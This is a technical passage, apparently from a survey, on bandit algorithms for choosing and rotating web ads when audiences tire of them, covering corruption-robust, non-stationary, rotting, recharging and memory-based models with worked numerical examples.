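for some fixed gaps $\Delta_a$ and a constant $C \ge 0$. They call this a self-bounding constraint. The logarithmic bound then holds with $C$ added to it. Nothing in the condition requires click rates to be constant or independent of what the site has shown.

If fatigue lowers all click rates by the same number of percentage points, the gaps don't change and the condition holds with $C = 0$. Pseudo-regret stays logarithmic even though the site's own choices caused the drop. If fatigue instead halves click rates of 5% and 4%, the gap shrinks from 0.01 to 0.005. The condition still holds with $\Delta = 0.005$, but the leading term of the bound doubles.

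Side-by-side comparisons satisfy the condition exactly. Suppose a site shows two ads at a time and records only which one the visitor prefers. One copy of Tsallis-INF picks the left ad and another picks the right. As the right-hand copy learns to pick better ads, every ad on the left wins less often, but the gaps between their chances of winning stay the same. Each copy therefore faces a reactive environment with fixed gaps, and Zimmert and Seldin get logarithmic regret for the pair.

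An algorithm can have low pseudo-regret and still run a poor campaign. In the earlier example, Tsallis-INF meets its logarithmic guarantee by settling on the sensational ad at a rate of 3%, even though showing only the other ad would have kept the rate at 4%.

Fatigue with the particular ad being shown is much harder to fit into the condition, because it can reverse the ranking. Suppose each of two ads is clicked 5% of the time when people are fresh to it and 3% after a long run, and recovers while the other ad runs. The better ad is then whichever one has not been running recently. Because neither ad keeps a lead, the mismatch with any fixed gaps can grow in proportion to $T$, leaving only the general bound of about 5,660 clicks for two ads and a million page views. That bound is relative to a single ad, so it doesn't account for what the site could gain by rotating the two.

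An exception is fatigue that settles early, which is almost as easy for Tsallis-INF as no reaction at all. For example, the ad that gets 6% for its first 1,000 showings and 2% afterwards might compete with a steady 4% ad. If we treat the steady ad as the best one, with a gap of 0.02, the only mismatch is in those first 1,000 showings, each of which gains 0.02 clicks instead of losing the 0.02 that the gap predicts. The mismatch is therefore at most $0.04 \times 1{,}000 = 40$, and the condition holds with $C = 40$ for any algorithm. Over a million page views, the logarithmic bound is then about 3,520 clicks, lower than the general one. But if the ad stays good for 500,000 showings, $C$ is 20,000 and only the general bound is useful.

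### Click fraud and other corrupted data

Data can also be mostly stochastic with some false entries. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of a bot that keeps making searches that trigger a certain ad but never clicks on it. The ad's click rate looks poor, so a competitor's ad takes its place.

A corruption budget $C$ measures how much an adversary changes the rewards. At every page view, each ad first gets a true reward from its fixed distribution. The adversary, who knows the past and the algorithm's current probabilities but not which ad it will draw, may then change the rewards. $C$ is the sum, over all page views, of the largest change to any one ad's reward at that page view. When rewards are clicks, $C$ is at most the number of page views the adversary tampered with.

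A small amount of fraud can ruin an algorithm that eliminates ads. The algorithm drops an ad after a number of showings of order $\log T$, so a bot that corrupts those first showings can make it drop the best ad permanently. Lykouris and colleagues avoid this by running several copies of the elimination algorithm in parallel and giving some far less traffic than others. A copy that handles one page view in a hundred receives only about 5 of 500 fraudulent ones. It learns slowly, but fraud is less likely to mislead it, so when it eliminates an ad, the faster copies must drop that ad too.

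The regret of this method grows in proportion to $C$. With the constants left out, its bound on pseudo-regret is

$$\sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{KC + \log T}{\Delta_a}\,\log(KT)$$

and the algorithm doesn't need to know $C$. Lykouris and colleagues also prove that linear growth is unavoidable in one respect. If an algorithm has pseudo-regret of order $\log T/\Delta$ on clean data, some corruption of size $C$ gives it regret of order $C$ with a probability that does not shrink as $T$ grows.

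Tsallis-INF does better on average, because corrupted data satisfy the self-bounding constraint with a constant of twice the corruption budget $C$. When $C$ is large, the algorithm's pseudo-regret grows like $\sqrt{C\sum_a \log T/\Delta_a}$. This is compatible with the lower bound, which applies to the regret of individual campaigns, because pseudo-regret averages over campaigns and good ones can offset bad ones.

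In a campaign with ten ads, gaps of 0.1 and a hundred million page views, 100,000 fraudulent views raise the bound for Tsallis-INF from 7,810 clicks to about 78,700, still well below the general bound of 126,500. The formula for the elimination method gives almost two billion, so it guarantees nothing for this campaign. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) sharpens the logarithmic factors and derives both kinds of bound from a single calculation. As corruption increases, its bound grows smoothly from order $\log T$ to order $\sqrt{KT}$. If all the weaker ads have the same gap $\Delta$, the bound reaches order $\sqrt{KT}$ when the corruption $C$ is about $\Delta T$, the best ad's total lead across the campaign.

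EXP3++ has an advantage when somebody chooses in advance which observations to alter. Its regret stays within a power of $\log T$ even if they alter up to $t\Delta/4$ of the observations from the first $t$ page views, which is 2.5% of them when the gap $\Delta$ is 0.1. Zimmert and Seldin have been unable to prove this for Tsallis-INF.

These results fit fraud better than fatigue. A corruption budget works when most visitors respond as they always have. If an audience has permanently tired of an ad, click rates differ from the original ones on nearly every page view, so $C$ grows with the length of the campaign.

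### What no algorithm can combine

Tsallis-INF's bounds are on pseudo-regret, which is a limitation when customers react. If losses don't depend on the algorithm's choices, a pseudo-regret bound that holds for all such losses also holds for expected regret, but this may not be true against an adaptive adversary. Auer and Chiang prove that any algorithm with pseudo-regret of order $\log T$ on stochastic data will, against some adaptive adversary, have expected regret that grows almost in proportion to $T$ instead of staying near $\sqrt{T}$.

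The construction has two ads. Ad 1 always gives a reward of 1/2, and ad 2 gives 3/8 on average. The campaign has phases, each three times as long as the one before. An algorithm with logarithmic regret shows ad 2 so rarely that in at least one phase it shows that ad only a few times. In that phase the adversary raises ad 2's average reward to 5/8, and the algorithm may well not detect the change.

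Suppose the first phases are 10,000, 30,000 and 90,000 page views long and the change comes in the third. An algorithm that doesn't detect the change earns 11,250 fewer rewards in that phase than ad 2 would have, after leading ad 2 by only 5,000 before it. An algorithm that does detect it can switch and finish with more rewards than either ad alone would have earned, and in pseudo-regret those lucky campaigns make up for the unlucky ones. The adaptive adversary prevents this by returning ad 2's average to 3/8 as soon as the algorithm has shown ad 2 more than a few times in that phase.

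The adversary is partly realistic, since an ad that is good until the site starts to show it is an extreme case of wear-out. However, the timing is artificial, because the ad becomes attractive just when the algorithm has nearly stopped exploring.

The result applies to any algorithm whose stochastic regret grows more slowly than $\log^2 T$. It doesn't cover the algorithm of Bubeck and Slivkins, whose stochastic regret grows at about that rate and whose expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, against adaptive adversaries too. A site that wants this stronger guarantee therefore has to accept regret larger by a factor of about $\log T$ when customers don't react.

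A similar conflict arises when a site only wants to find the best ad, for example in a test before the main campaign, and doesn't mind losing clicks during the test. *Best of both worlds* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2018) studies a test of fixed length that ends with the choice of one ad. If rewards are arbitrary, picking ads uniformly at random is close to optimal. If click rates are fixed, moving traffic quickly to the strongest contenders is better. No algorithm can always match the best error rate in both cases. The paper's main results now have machine-checked proofs.

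How many extra page views a robust algorithm needs depends on the gaps between the best ad's click rate and the others'. Suppose there are 50 ads, the runner-up is one percentage point below the best, and the gaps for the rest grow with the square root of their rank, up to five points. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a robust algorithm then needs about five times as many page views as one that relies on fixed click rates, and uniform testing needs 25 times as many. If all the gaps are equal, all three methods need about the same number.

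Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give a simple robust algorithm. It ranks the ads by their estimated total rewards so far and shows each with probability proportional to one over its rank, so the second ad is half as likely to be shown as the first, and the third is a third as likely. With ten ads, the current leader gets 34% of the traffic and the last ad 3.4%. The algorithm's guarantee assumes that rewards don't depend on which ads the test has shown, so it doesn't cover people who tire of an ad during the test.

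### Related ads and existing rotations

The algorithms described so far learn about each ad separately, which is inefficient if a site has a thousand ads built from a few pictures, slogans and discounts. In a linear bandit, each ad is a list of $d$ features and its expected loss is a weighted sum of them, so showing one ad gives information about others. A clearly poor ad can be worth showing if it helps to tell two good ones apart. The difficulty of such a problem is measured by $c^*$, the least regret at which an algorithm can collect enough information to rule out every weaker ad. It can be far smaller than $1/\Delta_{\min}$.

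Until 2026, only an algorithm that tests for stochastic data and then switches had a best-of-both-worlds guarantee in terms of $c^*$. The bounds for Tsallis-INF-style algorithms grew with $1/\Delta_{\min}$. Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, gave an algorithm of this style with a $c^*$ guarantee for a finite set of ads. Its regret is of order $c^*\log K\log T$ on stochastic data and $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ in general. For a thousand ads with ten features and a million page views, the general bound is about 8,300 before constants, compared with 31,600 for $\sqrt{KT}$.

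The guarantee is weaker when the data are corrupted. Zhao and Tan's bound grows only like $\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is the amount of corruption, but its coefficient depends on the smallest gap. They prove that this dependence cannot in general be replaced by $c^*$, so a problem that is easy to learn from clean data can still be easy to disrupt.

A site operator with a decent existing ad rotation may care most about not doing worse than it. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) combines this protection with the usual worst-case and stochastic guarantees. Expected regret against the existing rotation, the baseline, is of order $\log T$. Expected regret against any fixed choice is about $\sqrt{T}$ in the worst case and a power of $\log T$ on stochastic data. The results also cover showing several ads at once and observing the response to each.

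Their algorithm, DUET, mixes the baseline with a learning algorithm and initially gives each half the weight. It adjusts the mixture using two tests on the estimated losses. If the learner's estimated regret exceeds its current limit, DUET doubles the limit and restarts with less weight on the learner. If instead the baseline has fallen far enough behind the best fixed choice, DUET doubles the learner's weight. The learner therefore gets more traffic only after building an estimated lead large enough to offset later mistakes.

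The baseline must show every ad with positive probability, so that ordinary traffic also provides data on every ad. Without this condition, keeping regret against the baseline logarithmic can force regret of order $T/\log T$ against the best choice. The stochastic guarantee also assumes a unique best choice, as do Zhao and Tan's stochastic results. Ito removed this assumption for Tsallis-INF, but these results for newer settings still make it.

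DUET's protection is weaker when customers react to repeated ads, because its regret is measured against what the baseline would have earned at each page view given the ads people have actually seen. Suppose people responded to ads 4% of the time under the old rotation, and DUET then shows one ad so often that the response rate for every ad drops to 3%. The baseline would now get only 3% too, so DUET's regret can be almost zero while the site earns a quarter less than before.

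## Can an algorithm track or model the reaction?

Best-of-both-worlds guarantees compare an algorithm with showing a single ad throughout, so they don't cover what a site could gain by switching ads at the right time. To get those gains, an algorithm can track click rates as they change or model how showing an ad changes them. Tracking needs fewer assumptions but responds only after click rates have changed. A model can predict when people will tire of an ad or when its click rate will recover, as long as the model's assumptions are right.

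### Forgetting old clicks

The simplest way to track a click rate is to drop old results or give them less weight. A sliding window averages only the latest results, while discounting reduces the weight of each result a little with every new one. In the earlier example, where ad A drops from 6% to 2% after 1,000 showings and ad B always gets 4%, a rule that used A's whole record switched 1,000 showings too late. With a window of 200 showings, A's average falls to 4% after 100 showings at the new rate. Discounting by 0.5% per showing, which keeps about the same amount of usable data, takes about 138 showings to reach 4%.

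A short window makes the average noisier. While A is still at 6%, its average over 200 showings falls below 4% about 8% of the time by chance, and the rule would then drop the better ad. With a window of 2,000 showings, the rule would almost never make this mistake, but it would take 1,000 showings to react to the real change.

If the window covers page views instead of showings, it also makes a site retest old ads. When an ad hasn't run during the window, UCB has no data on it, so its bonus becomes very large and the site shows it again. The site can discover this way that a rested ad has recovered, but the timing depends on the window's length, not on how long people need to recover.

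How fast to forget depends on how much click rates change. Gur (2014), in *Sequential Optimization in Changing Environments*, proposed measuring this with a variation budget. Li and Li (2025), in *Constrained Feedback Learning for Non-Stationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, write the bandit version as

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_a \left|\mu_{a,t+1}-\mu_{a,t}\right| \le V_T$$

where $\mu_{a,t}$ is the click probability of ad $a$ at page view $t$. One sudden drop from 6% to 2% uses up 0.04 of the budget, and so does a slow slide of the same size. The matching measure of performance is dynamic regret, which compares the algorithm with whichever ad has the highest click probability at each page view.

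The best possible worst-case dynamic regret is of order $K^{1/3}V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. We can see where this comes from by restarting EXP3 every $L$ page views:

- Within each stretch, EXP3 loses about $\sqrt{KL}$ clicks relative to the best single ad. There are $T/L$ stretches, so this adds up to $T\sqrt{K/L}$.
- The best single ad in a stretch can itself fall behind the best ad of the moment, but by no more than about twice the change during that stretch. Over the campaign, this adds at most $2V_TL$.

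Shortening the stretches raises the first loss and lowers the second. The two balance when $L$ is about $K^{1/3}(T/V_T)^{2/3}$, which gives the $T^{2/3}$ rate. For two ads, a million page views and a budget $V_T$ of 0.04, the site should restart about every 108,000 page views, and the rate comes to about 4,300 clicks, ignoring constant factors.

This calculation requires the site to know $V_T$, which it usually doesn't. MASTER was meant to remove this requirement for a wide range of bandit algorithms by restarting them whenever their results violated their regret bounds. However, *DARLING* (2026) identifies an error in MASTER's regret analysis that appears to have no easy fix, so its guarantee currently lacks a valid proof. MASTER's thresholds are also too high to detect changes in campaigns of realistic length, according to *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*.

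### Waiting for a change before forgetting

The method in *Detection Augmented Learning* runs an ordinary bandit algorithm most of the time and forces some showings of every ad to collect extra data. A statistical test checks each ad's results for a change. The bandit algorithm keeps all of its data until the test finds a change, then discards the data and starts again.

One of the two detectors is the generalized likelihood ratio test. It tries every way of splitting an ad's $n$ results into an earlier and a later part, and measures how much better two click rates fit the data than one. For a split after $k$ results, this is

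$$k\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:k},\hat\mu_{1:n}) + (n-k)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{k+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})$$

where $\hat\mu_{1:k}$ is the average of the first $k$ results, and so on. In the experiments, the alarm goes off if this exceeds $\ln(n^{3/2}\sqrt{T})$ for any split.

Suppose ad A's click rate is 6% for its first 10,000 showings and then drops to 2%, in a campaign of a million page views. Ignoring random variation, the test detects the drop after about 1,200 showings at the new rate, while A's overall average takes 10,000 to fall to 4%. If the drop comes after only 1,000 showings, the test takes about 4,200 more and the average only 1,000. The test is slower in this case because the first 1,000 showings brought only 60 clicks, which is weak evidence of A's earlier click rate, and because the threshold must be high enough to avoid false alarms throughout the campaign. A detector is therefore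 most useful for ads with a long record.

With ten ads and a million page views, the schedule in the theorem forces one showing of each ad and then no more for about 1.2 million page views, so the campaign ends before the second round. The guarantee also needs enough forced showings between changes for the detector to work, so it can't apply to a campaign this short. The version used in the experiments, at least when the set of arms is finite, also gives the detector results from ordinary showings, and these, rather than the forced showings, probably account for most of its success.

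In simulations of 50,000 rounds with about 9, 76 or 660 abrupt changes, that version had lower regret than the competing methods, with the largest advantage when changes were rare. It also did well on nine real datasets, including click logs and ad recommendations. When click rates drifted at the slowest speed tested, a method based on discounting had 7.3 times as much regret as that version in one type of problem and 3.4 times as much in another. In two of the three types, though, discounting had lower regret once the drift was fast enough. None of these tests included a reacting audience. A log records how people responded to the ads they saw, so replaying it can't show how they would have responded to a different sequence.

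### How often to check the rejected ads

To track changes, a site has to keep testing ads that look worse, which loses clicks if they stay worse. If click rates change $S-1$ times, the best possible dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{SKT}$, while the best possible static (ordinary) regret is of order $\sqrt{KT}$. Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, studied whether one algorithm can achieve both.

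An algorithm can't track or model the reaction of an adaptive adversary. The construction behind this result resembles Auer and Chiang's, in which a poor ad becomes good when the site rarely tests it and turns bad again once the site does. Ad 1 always has a loss of 1/2, while ad 2 has a loss of 0 during its good stretches and 1 otherwise. Testing ad 2 therefore adds to the site's losses and gains it almost nothing. With $S=100$ and a million page views, an algorithm with static regret of about $\sqrt{T}$, or 1,000, must have dynamic regret of about $S\sqrt{T}$, or 100,000, ignoring constants. An algorithm designed only for dynamic regret could reduce that to about 10,000.

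Against an oblivious adversary, a good stretch doesn't end because the site finds it, so testing can gain more than it loses. Suppose a campaign has 1,000 blocks of 1,000 page views each, and the site tests ad 2 about once every 32 page views. In a block where ad 2 never becomes good, the tests add about 16 to the total loss. If ad 2 becomes good for 500 page views, the site finds it after about 32 of them and ends the block at least 218 ahead of ad 1. The site doesn't know in advance which blocks are worth the extra testing, but Qian and Wei show how to learn this over time while keeping both kinds of regret near their best possible rates.

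The algorithm needs to know $S$, and it assumes that one showing reveals an ad's exact loss. With clicks, one showing reveals almost nothing about that loss, so the result is not yet ready for practical use. An audience that tires of ads also falls between the two adversaries. An ad gets worse because the site shows it, but usually not at the first showing, so the site still earns something from finding a good ad.

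### Why tracking can't plan a rest

All of these methods assume that click rates change independently of which ads the site shows. They don't predict that showing an ad will wear it out, so they never pause an ad to let its click rate recover.

Dynamic regret doesn't reveal this weakness. In the earlier example, always picking the better ad of the moment has zero dynamic regret, even though it gets 2.1% and alternating the two ads gets 3.5%.

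The variation budget also becomes very large if fatigue comes and goes. Suppose the click rate of one of two ads falls by two percentage points and recovers every 1,000 page views. Over a million page views these changes add up to 40, and the $T^{2/3}$ rate comes to about 43,000 lost clicks. If the two ads are never more than two points apart, choosing the worse one every time would lose at most 20,000.

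Tracking can also make a rested ad harder to bring back. A site drops an ad when its latest results are poor, and a tracking algorithm relies most on those results.

### Ads that only wear out

The simplest model of the reaction is a rotting bandit in which each ad's click rate falls only when that ad is shown and never recovers. The site then doesn't have to plan ahead and can always show the ad with the highest next click rate.

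Suppose ad A starts at a rate of 5% and ad B at 4.5%, each loses a fifth of its rate every time the same person sees it, and that person will see five ads.

| Showing of that ad | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad A | 5% | 4% | 3.2% | 2.56% | 2.05% |
| Ad B | 4.5% | 3.6% | 2.88% | 2.30% | 1.84% |

Every schedule collects some number of entries from the left of each row. The five highest entries in the table are 5%, 4.5%, 4%, 3.6% and 3.2%. Both rows fall from left to right, so the site collects exactly these five by always taking the higher of the two rows' next entries. It gets 0.203 clicks per person, compared with 0.168 for A alone. Levine and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for any number of ads and any falling rates. If a rate could rise, a high entry might come after a low one, and the proof would fail.

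In practice, the site has to estimate the next click rate from past clicks, but older clicks come from a time when the rate was higher. Levine and colleagues use a fixed window of each ad's last $M$ showings. The site shows every ad $M$ times and then keeps choosing the ad with the best average over its window. This gives regret of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. However, for ten ads, a million page views and click rates up to 6%, their formula gives an $M$ of about 34,000, so the site spends a third of the campaign showing all the ads equally.

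Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2019), in *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, use windows of every length instead. At each page view, their algorithm, FEWA, does the following:

1. Start with all the ads and a window of one showing.
2. Average each remaining ad's last $h$ results, where $h$ is the length of the window. Drop any ad whose average is below the best one by more than chance could explain.
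3. If one of the remaining ads has only $h$ showings in total, show it. Otherwise, lengthen the window by one and repeat step 2.

A short window can reveal a large recent drop, while a long one has enough data to detect a small difference. The algorithm repeats these comparisons at every page view, so an ad it ruled out earlier can return when the others wear out. A faster version uses only windows of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so it checks about 20 lengths instead of up to a million.

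Falling click rates make this problem hardly more difficult than fixed ones would, for two reasons. First, an ad's click rate doesn't change while the ad isn't running, so the site never has to retest it in case it has improved. Second, because rates only fall, old results can overstate an ad's current rate but, apart from noise, can't understate it. If they overstate it, the site shows the ad and gets the data that correct the mistake.

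The size of the loss follows from the same reasoning. Suppose the site shows an ad $h$ times more often than the best allocation would. The ad passed the comparison over those $h$ showings, so its average click rate during them can't have been far below the best available. The difference is at most about $4\sqrt{2\sigma^2\ln(1/\delta)/h}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $\delta$ is a small error probability. The extra showings therefore lose at most about

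$$4\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,h\,\ln(1/\delta)}$$

clicks. The extra showings of all $K$ ads together can't exceed $T$, so the total loss is of order $\sqrt{KT}$ apart from logarithms. This is the same order as the worst case with fixed click rates, even though the benchmark here is the best allocation of showings among all the ads and not the best single ad. According to Seznec and colleagues, no guarantee of this kind is known for EXP3.

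A sudden drop adds a little to the loss because no algorithm can predict it. For each ad, this adds at most about twice the size of the largest drop, however long the campaign. The main term of the bound is much larger. For ten ads and a million page views, the full bound is about 76,600 clicks, more than the 60,000 that an ad with a 6% click rate would get. In the simulations, FEWA did better than the fixed-window algorithm.

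FEWA estimates only the next click rate, but an algorithm can predict further ahead if the general shape of the decline is known. Levine and colleagues also give an algorithm that picks, from a known list of wear-out curves, the one whose predicted total is closest to the ad's actual total. In simulations where all rewards fell towards zero, this algorithm beat every other method in all 100 runs, but its list included the true curves.

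Wear-out does make the problem harder if a site has an endless supply of new ads. A nearly perfect new ad is always available, so the site has to search again whenever an ad wears out, whereas a site with a fixed set of ads is compared only with what those ads can still earn. *An Adaptive Approach for Infinitely Many-armed Bandits under Generalized Rotting Constraints* (Kim, Vojnović and Yun, 2024) presents an algorithm for the endless case. It runs one ad until its results, over some window, fall clearly below a threshold, then discards it and tries a new one. If new ads' average rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the ads lose a total of 1 over a million showings, the regret is of order 10,000, compared with 1,000 if they didn't wear out.

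### Ads that recover

If an ad recovers when rested, the ad with the highest current click rate may not be the best choice. In one of several models of recovery, Kleinberg and Immorlica's recharging bandits (2018), an arm's reward grows with the time since the algorithm last chose it. Suppose ad A's click rate is 2% if it also ran at the previous page view, 3.5% if it last ran two page views ago, 4.5% if three, and 5% if four or more, while ad B's rate is always 3%. A site that always shows the ad with the higher current rate returns to A once A reaches 3.5%, so it alternates the ads and averages 3.25%. Showing A at every third page view and B at the others would average 3.5%.

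In the rebounding bandits of Leqi and colleagues (2021), fatigue also accumulates. In a simple version, each ad has a fatigue level $s$ that changes by

$$s_{t+1} = \lambda\,(s_t + u_t)$$

where $u_t$ is 1 if the site shows the ad at page view $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is below 1. With $\lambda=0.5$, a base rate of 5% and a loss of one percentage point per unit of fatigue, an ad that runs all the time settles at 4%. If it runs at every other page view, it gets 4.67%, so a site with two such ads should alternate them. Picking the higher current rate leads to exactly this. As Darmasubramanian and colleagues report, Leqi and colleagues proved that this greedy rule is optimal when all arms have the same base reward and the same pattern of fatigue. When they differ, it can fail, as it does for ads A and B in the recharging example.

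*Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader model called ROGUE, for "reducing or gaining unknown efficacy". Each arm has a fixed effect and a changing state. The algorithm is given the rule for how choosing or resting an arm changes its state, but not the arm's effect or starting state.

ROGUE-TS is a form of Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over each arm's effect and state, draws a value from each distribution and chooses the arm with the highest predicted reward. It then uses the result to update the chosen arm's distribution and moves every arm's state forward according to the known rule. This lets it raise its estimate for a resting arm without new data, which a tracking algorithm can't do.

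ROGUE-TS still picks the arm that looks best now, so it can bring back an arm too early. Its regret bound, of order $T^{3/4}$, doesn't include the resulting loss, because the proof compares the arms in the states that the algorithm's choices have produced.

Li and colleagues tested ROGUE-TS with data from a trial that tried to get office workers to sit less. Every 30 minutes during the workday, the trial sent a worker a prompt to stand, a prompt to move, or nothing. The reward was how much less the worker sat in the following half hour than in the one before. Li and colleagues fitted a ROGUE model to these records and used it to run 20 simulations of 1,000 decisions each. The two ROGUE algorithms did better than ordinary Thompson sampling and an EXP3 variant for changing rewards. Li and colleagues report that ROGUE-TS added nearly one minute of standing per half hour compared with the next-best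 method. That method is probably not the older ROGUE algorithm, because the regret of ROGUE-TS was approaching that algorithm's but had not reached it by the end.

ROGUE-TS chose messages only for simulated workers, who followed the kind of rule that the algorithm assumes. The experiment therefore gives an idea of how much such a model helps if it is right, but it doesn't test whether real people behave that way.

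### When one ad tires people of similar ads

Rotting and recharging bandits treat each ad's fatigue separately, but someone who has seen three jokes from the same advertiser may also be tired of the fourth. Bandits with memory describe each ad by its features, such as humor or a discount, so that fatigue can spread between similar ads. If $x$ is the list of features and $\theta$ the appeal of each feature, the expected reward is $\langle x, A\theta\rangle$, with a memory matrix

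$$A = \left(I + \sum_{s} x_s x_s^{\top}\right)^{\gamma}$$

where the sum covers the last $m$ ads. If $\gamma$ is negative, repeating a feature makes it less appealing, and if $\gamma$ is positive, repetition makes it more appealing.

Suppose humor adds 5 percentage points to the click rate and a discount adds 4. A purely humorous ad has features (1, 0), a mixed ad (0.8, 0.6) and a pure discount ad (0, 1). With $\gamma=-1/2$, three showings of the humorous ad halve the appeal of humor. The humorous ad's click rate falls from 5% to 2.5% and the mixed ad's from 6.4% to 4.4%, but the discount ad's stays at 4%.

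In 2024, Clerici and colleagues gave an algorithm for this model that plans a block of ads, shows them all and only then updates its estimates. As with EXP3's batches, what people saw before a block affects only its first $m$ ads. Those ads can lose clicks, and longer blocks reduce their total number because there are fewer blocks. But in the original analysis, the error in estimating the best block grew with its length. The best compromise was a block length of order $T^{1/4}$, which gave regret of order $T^{3/4}$. For a million page views, that is a length of about 32 and regret of about 31,600, ignoring constants.

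In August 2026, Ann and colleagues showed that this rate came from the earlier proof and not from the algorithm. The algorithm chooses all the ads in a block using the same information, but the proof treated them as separate, successive decisions. This widened the error margins in proportion to the block's length. Treating the block as one decision avoids the widening, so the blocks can be much longer. The same algorithm then has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 for a million page views before other factors. Ann and colleagues also extended the model to clicks, for which a linear model can predict probabilities below 0 or above 1.

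Their bound for linear rewards still includes a loss due to memory of order $\sqrt{dmT}$, where $d$ is the number of features, so this loss grows with the square root of the campaign's length. In October 2026, Liu and Jia reduced this growth to a logarithmic one by giving up fixed blocks. Their algorithm treats the last $m$ ads as a state, plans ahead from it, and changes its plan only when it has roughly doubled its information. After each change, the new plan replaces the old history within $m$ page views, so the added loss is limited, and the algorithm needs only about $d\ln T$ changes. For ten features, a memory of five ads and a million page views, the memory term falls from about 7,100 to about 700, ignoring constants. At 100 million page views, it falls from 71,000 to 920.

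The rest of the regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, as in a linear bandit without memory, and a lower bound shows that neither term can be much smaller. Regret is measured against the best possible sequence of ads, so it includes everything the site could gain by rotating them. In simulations, the algorithm had at least 61% less regret than its competitors. Liu and Jia also tested it with real traces from caching systems, whose memory works in a known way, unlike an audience's. The algorithm must be given the memory matrix and the memory length in advance, and it learns only the appeal of the features.

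Another paper from October 2026 doesn't assume that the site knows how people react. In Hwang and colleagues' model, each ad changes a hidden state of the audience, and the state and the next ad together determine the reward. The algorithm has to learn both effects from the rewards alone. An earlier method explored at random, then settled on a plan and never revised it, which gave regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Hwang and colleagues' algorithm revises the plan after every block, which reduces the order to $\sqrt{T}$. It relies on the approximation mentioned earlier, which replaces a fading memory with a limited one. But with ten features and a memory of five ads, it has to estimate 500 numbers, compared with 10 for Liu and Jia. Its regret is also measured against a sequence of ads fixed in advance, not against plans that respond to what people do.

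### How to space a fixed number of ads

*Ads that Stick* starts from the opposite end. Darmasubramanian and colleagues assume that the advertiser already knows how people react, and work out when to show the ads. As described earlier, each ad has a benefit that depends on how many came before, minus an annoyance that fades by a factor of $\delta$ per unit of time. For a fixed number of ads, only the total annoyance depends on the timing, so the best schedule minimizes

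$$\sum_{j<i}\delta^{\,t_i-t_j}$$

Even spacing is close to optimal when annoyance fades quickly. When it fades slowly, the best schedule moves ads towards the beginning and the end of the campaign. For four ads in 30 days, with $\delta=0.9$ per day, the best days are about 0, 9, 21 and 30. With $\delta=0.98$, the best schedule is two ads on day 0 and two on day 30.

This happens because slowly fading annoyance falls almost in a straight line over 30 days. Minimizing total annoyance is then nearly the same as maximizing the total time between all pairs of ads, which puts half the ads at each end of the period. Even spacing isn't much worse in this example, with a total annoyance of 4.33 compared with 4.18 for the best schedule, a difference of about 3.5%.

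Darmasubramanian and colleagues cite values of $\delta$ between 0.7 and 0.99 from earlier work, but these values mean little without their unit of time. In the example, bunching all four ads is best only if more than half of the annoyance from day 0 remains on day 30. They also cite experiments in which people found ads less intrusive at the start of a video or podcast than in the middle. This only partly agrees with the model, because an ad in the middle also interrupts the video or podcast. The model allows two ads at the same instant for a fixed extra annoyance, which is probably too low if they are the same ad.

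### What each model takes for granted

| Approach | What the site must know or assume | What the algorithm learns | What its regret is measured against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows and discounting | How fast click rates change | Current click rates | The best ad at each moment |
| Rotting bandit (FEWA) | Showings never raise a click rate, and rests don't change it | Each ad's next click rate | The best allocation of showings |
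| ROGUE-TS | How showings and rests change each arm's state | Each arm's effect and starting state | The best arm in the current state |
| Memory, known reaction | How long people remember and how fatigue spreads | The appeal of each feature | The best sequence |
| Memory, unknown reaction | The reaction is linear and fades | The appeal and the reaction | The best sequence fixed in advance |

The rotting model fails when people recover from ad fatigue. Suppose ads A and B each have a 5% click rate when people are fresh and 3% when they are tired, and their click rates recover fully after a rest, while ad C always gets 4%. FEWA shows A and B until their results fall below C's, then stays with C, because in its model a resting ad never improves. Rotating A and B with long enough rests would get 5%, so FEWA loses 10,000 clicks per million page views, however much data it collects. New visitors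 can cause the same problem without any recovery, since they raise the click rate of an ad that everyone else is tired of.

Wear-in causes the opposite error, because FEWA relies on an ad's recent results and so underestimates how well the next showing would do. Once FEWA drops the ad, the ad rarely gets the showings that would correct the estimate. ROGUE and the memory matrix of Ann and colleagues can both represent an ad that improves with repetition. But the matrix uses a single $\gamma$, which makes repetition either always helpful or always harmful, so it can't describe an ad that wears in and then wears out.

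If fatigue spreads to all ads, a model that treats each ad separately can't learn that showing ad A reduced the response to ad B. It can therefore keep showing a sensational ad that makes people ignore everything on the page. The memory models can represent this effect if they include the right features.

Even with a model of the right form, an algorithm needs data to distinguish an ad the customer has tired of from one that was always weak. In the linear version of ROGUE, Li and colleagues show that not knowing a person's starting state is equivalent to losing up to $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ observations of each arm, where $\alpha$ is the share of the state that remains after each round. That is 3 observations if half of it remains, 19 if 90% remains and 99 if 98% remains. A typical visitor to a website may not see 99 ads, let alone 99 showings of one. Li and colleagues reduce the problem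 by assuming that an arm's effect is the same for everyone and only the state differs.

An algorithm that uses the wrong recovery time can also fail to collect the data that would reveal the error. Suppose ad A gets 5% after a rest of at least three page views and 2% otherwise, and ad B always gets 3%. A site that showed A at every fourth page view would average 3.5%. If its model sets the recovery time at one page view, the algorithm alternates the ads and A gets 2% each time. The algorithm treats these as results for a fully rested ad, so it estimates A's rested rate at 2% and settles on B at 3%.

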